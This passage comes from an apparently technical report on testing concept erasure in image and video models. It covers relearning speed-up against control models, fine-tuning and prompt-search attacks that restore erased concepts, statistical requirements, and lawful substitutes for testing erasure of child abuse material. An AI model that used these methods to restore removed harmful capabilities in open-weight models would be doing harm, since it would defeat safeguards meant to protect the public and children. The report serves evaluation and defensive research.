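| 100 | 55 | 9 | 10 |
| 200 | 70 | 21 | 22 |
| 400 | 76 | 42 | 43 |
| 800 | 78 | 66 | 65 |

To summarise the curves, choose a score $q$ and divide the number of steps the control needs to reach it by the number the erased model needs:

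$$\text{speed-up}(q) = \frac{n_{\text{control}}(q)}{n_{\text{erased}}(q)}$$

With linear interpolation between the measurements, the control reaches 40 per cent after about 371 steps, and the model erased by method A after about 70. The speed-up is 5.3, so method A probably left much of the concept in place. The model erased by method B needs about 381 steps, a speed-up of 0.97, and its whole curve stays close to the control's. If repeated runs agreed, this would be strong evidence that method B had removed the concept.

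The recovered share after 800 steps would not separate the two methods nearly as well. It is 97 per cent for method A and 82 per cent for method B, which makes both erasures look like failures even though method B's result is no worse than that of the control, which never had the concept.

Removing a concept still doesn't guarantee much protection. In the example, anyone willing to train method B's model for 800 steps can teach it to draw garbage trucks. If a concept is easy to learn, an adversary may need only an afternoon to restore it, even after complete removal.

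In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) ran this kind of comparison on small image models. They used several methods to erase the digit 1 from a model of handwritten digits and male faces from a model of celebrity portraits. They then briefly trained each erased model and a matching control on 20 examples of the missing concept. For faces, the erased models regained the concept 1.33 to 1.53 times as much as the control learned it, so the erasures had left something behind. For digits, the erased models regained the concept at most 0.32 times as much as the control learned it.

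Mandal and Gottwald take the result for digits as a sign of successful unlearning. But a model that had simply lost the digit should learn it about as fast as the control. Slower learning suggests that the erasure left an obstacle to training, and the model may still retain the digit. One of the erased models regained nothing, but it had also stopped drawing recognisable digits. A tester who finds slow relearning should therefore try another training method and check whether the model is also slow to learn unrelated things. The digit and face results come from single runs with 128 generated images per measurement, so small differences between methods mean little.

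### What a control would cost for video

Mandal and Gottwald left out the control for their largest model, an image transformer with 675 million parameters, because training another from scratch would have cost too much. The smallest Wan2.1 model has about twice as many parameters, and MiniMax H3 has about 49 times as many. A full control would roughly double the cost of training a video model, so few developers would pay for one just to test an erasure.

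Researchers could train fewer control models by leaving several concepts out of the same one. A model trained without garbage trucks, churches and parachutes could serve as the control for all three erasures, as long as the concepts don't overlap much. Researchers could also train two much smaller video models, one with the concept and one without, and use them to compare erasure methods. This would show which methods can remove a concept at a small scale, though the result might not hold for larger models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses models trained on filtered data as the standard for relearning in its language experiments.

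A developer about to train a new video model could leave a few harmless objects out of the footage and record which ones. Testers could later compare how fast the released model learns these objects with how fast it regains an erased one. This comparison is less exact than one using a second model, but cheaper. It would also avoid relying on accidental gaps, such as Wan2.1's inability to generate a tench.

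Once a control exists, testers can compare internal activations as well as outputs. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) did this with image classifiers and found that every unlearned model's features were closer to the original model's than to those of a model retrained without the data. Such comparisons are useful supporting evidence, but a video model whose features resemble the original's can't necessarily generate the concept.

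### Requirements for video

Every recovery curve should show the peak frame as well as the clip mean and, for a person's likeness, the longest unbroken appearance. The tester should keep clip length, frame rate and the detector's threshold the same throughout, and report the detector's false alarms.

If a tester generates 100 independent clips and none contains the concept, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clips, all without the concept. At five minutes a clip, this would take 250 hours on one graphics card. More clips also can't replace more training runs, because all the clips from one retrained model depend on how that run went. Testers need several seeds for the search or training, and then several for generating clips from each resulting model.

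Human raters should see shuffled clips from the original, erased, recovered and control models without knowing which model made each clip. Xie and colleagues kept their annotators blind and used majority votes. Asking raters separately whether each clip is distorted would help distinguish a missing face from a damaged one.

Quality checks should focus on content close to the erased concept, where damage is most likely. In image tests by Wei and colleagues, a model erased with MACE drew unrelated objects correctly 91.6 per cent of the time but similar objects only 79.4 per cent. Erasing bicycles, for example, made the model worse at drawing motorbikes. For nudity erasure, testers should check how well the model still generates swimmers, dancers, medical scenes and breastfeeding.

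Tests should also check whether erasure changes who appears under neutral prompts such as "a person". Wei and colleagues say that ESD consistently increased both gender and ethnic bias. Their main results support this for gender, but on the measure they report there, ESD's ethnic bias scores were equal to or lower than the original model's.

The tester should state whether the original model is public and whether the recovery used it, as PROBE's did. The relearning test in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* relies on the original even more heavily, since it trains an erased image model to match the original's predictions. Testing with and without the original would show how much recovery depends on it.

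Finally, the tests must use the exact files that the developer will release. A laboratory version that keeps its adapter separate may behave differently from a public version that merges it. If the public version keeps the adapter separate, the tester should also remove it and report what happens. The tests should cover compressed copies of the weights, any image-to-video version, and the model with its text encoder replaced by a public one, as a user might do.

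### How far existing tests go

No existing test covers the whole protocol. PROBE's three-point comparison, which scores the original, erased and probed models, comes closest for video, but it leaves out both kinds of fine-tuning.

| | Xie and colleagues (PROBE) | Wei and colleagues (EMMA) | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Video | Image | Language |
| Varied prompts | Limited | Extensive | Different question formats |
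| Prompt search | One method, one model | No | No |
| Frozen-weight probing | Yes | No | No |
| Benign fine-tuning | No | No | Yes |
| Targeted fine-tuning | No | No | Yes |
| Never-trained control | No | No | No |
| Repeated attacks | One seed | No attacks | Usually five seeds |

EMMA is a good template for the prompt tests and the checks on neighbouring concepts. Wei and colleagues present it as a test of whether erasure removes a concept from the model's representations, but prompts alone can show only that a concept remains, as the object descriptions did, not that it has been removed.

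According to Qi and colleagues, 2024 draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on misuse risks suggests durable safeguards as a possible way to manage the risks of open-weight models. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) finds no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight language models comprehensively test what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards.

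### When the law forbids the test

For child sexual abuse material, the most direct test of erasure is a crime in many countries. A tester can't lawfully generate the material to see whether the erasure works, or collect it to retrain the model. Britain's new offence of adapting a model to produce such material also rules out targeted fine-tuning for anyone without legal protection.

In November 2025 the British government announced that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the IWF, as authorised testers. This could let a developer check a video model before release. An academic lab without that status would still need a substitute, and one country's authorisation doesn't protect a tester in another.

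*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses images of a child wearing glasses as a lawful substitute for abuse material. It tests whether an image model can still combine a child with an ordinary attribute after pictures of children are filtered out of its training data. When the filter missed a small percentage of the pictures, some prompting strategies produced a child with glasses after only a few more attempts than an unfiltered model needed. Even after perfect filtering, fine-tuning could restore the model's ability to generate images of children. The study concludes that current filters of this kind offer no protection for open-weight models.

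A video version could use a clothed child performing a harmless action, which would test movement as well as appearance. Testers could measure adult nudity separately, using only adults. If the model easily relearned both, that would be a serious warning, because image and video models can often combine concepts learned separately. Good results would be less conclusive, because glasses and nudity may differ in how easily a model combines them with a child, and no lawful substitute can measure that difference.
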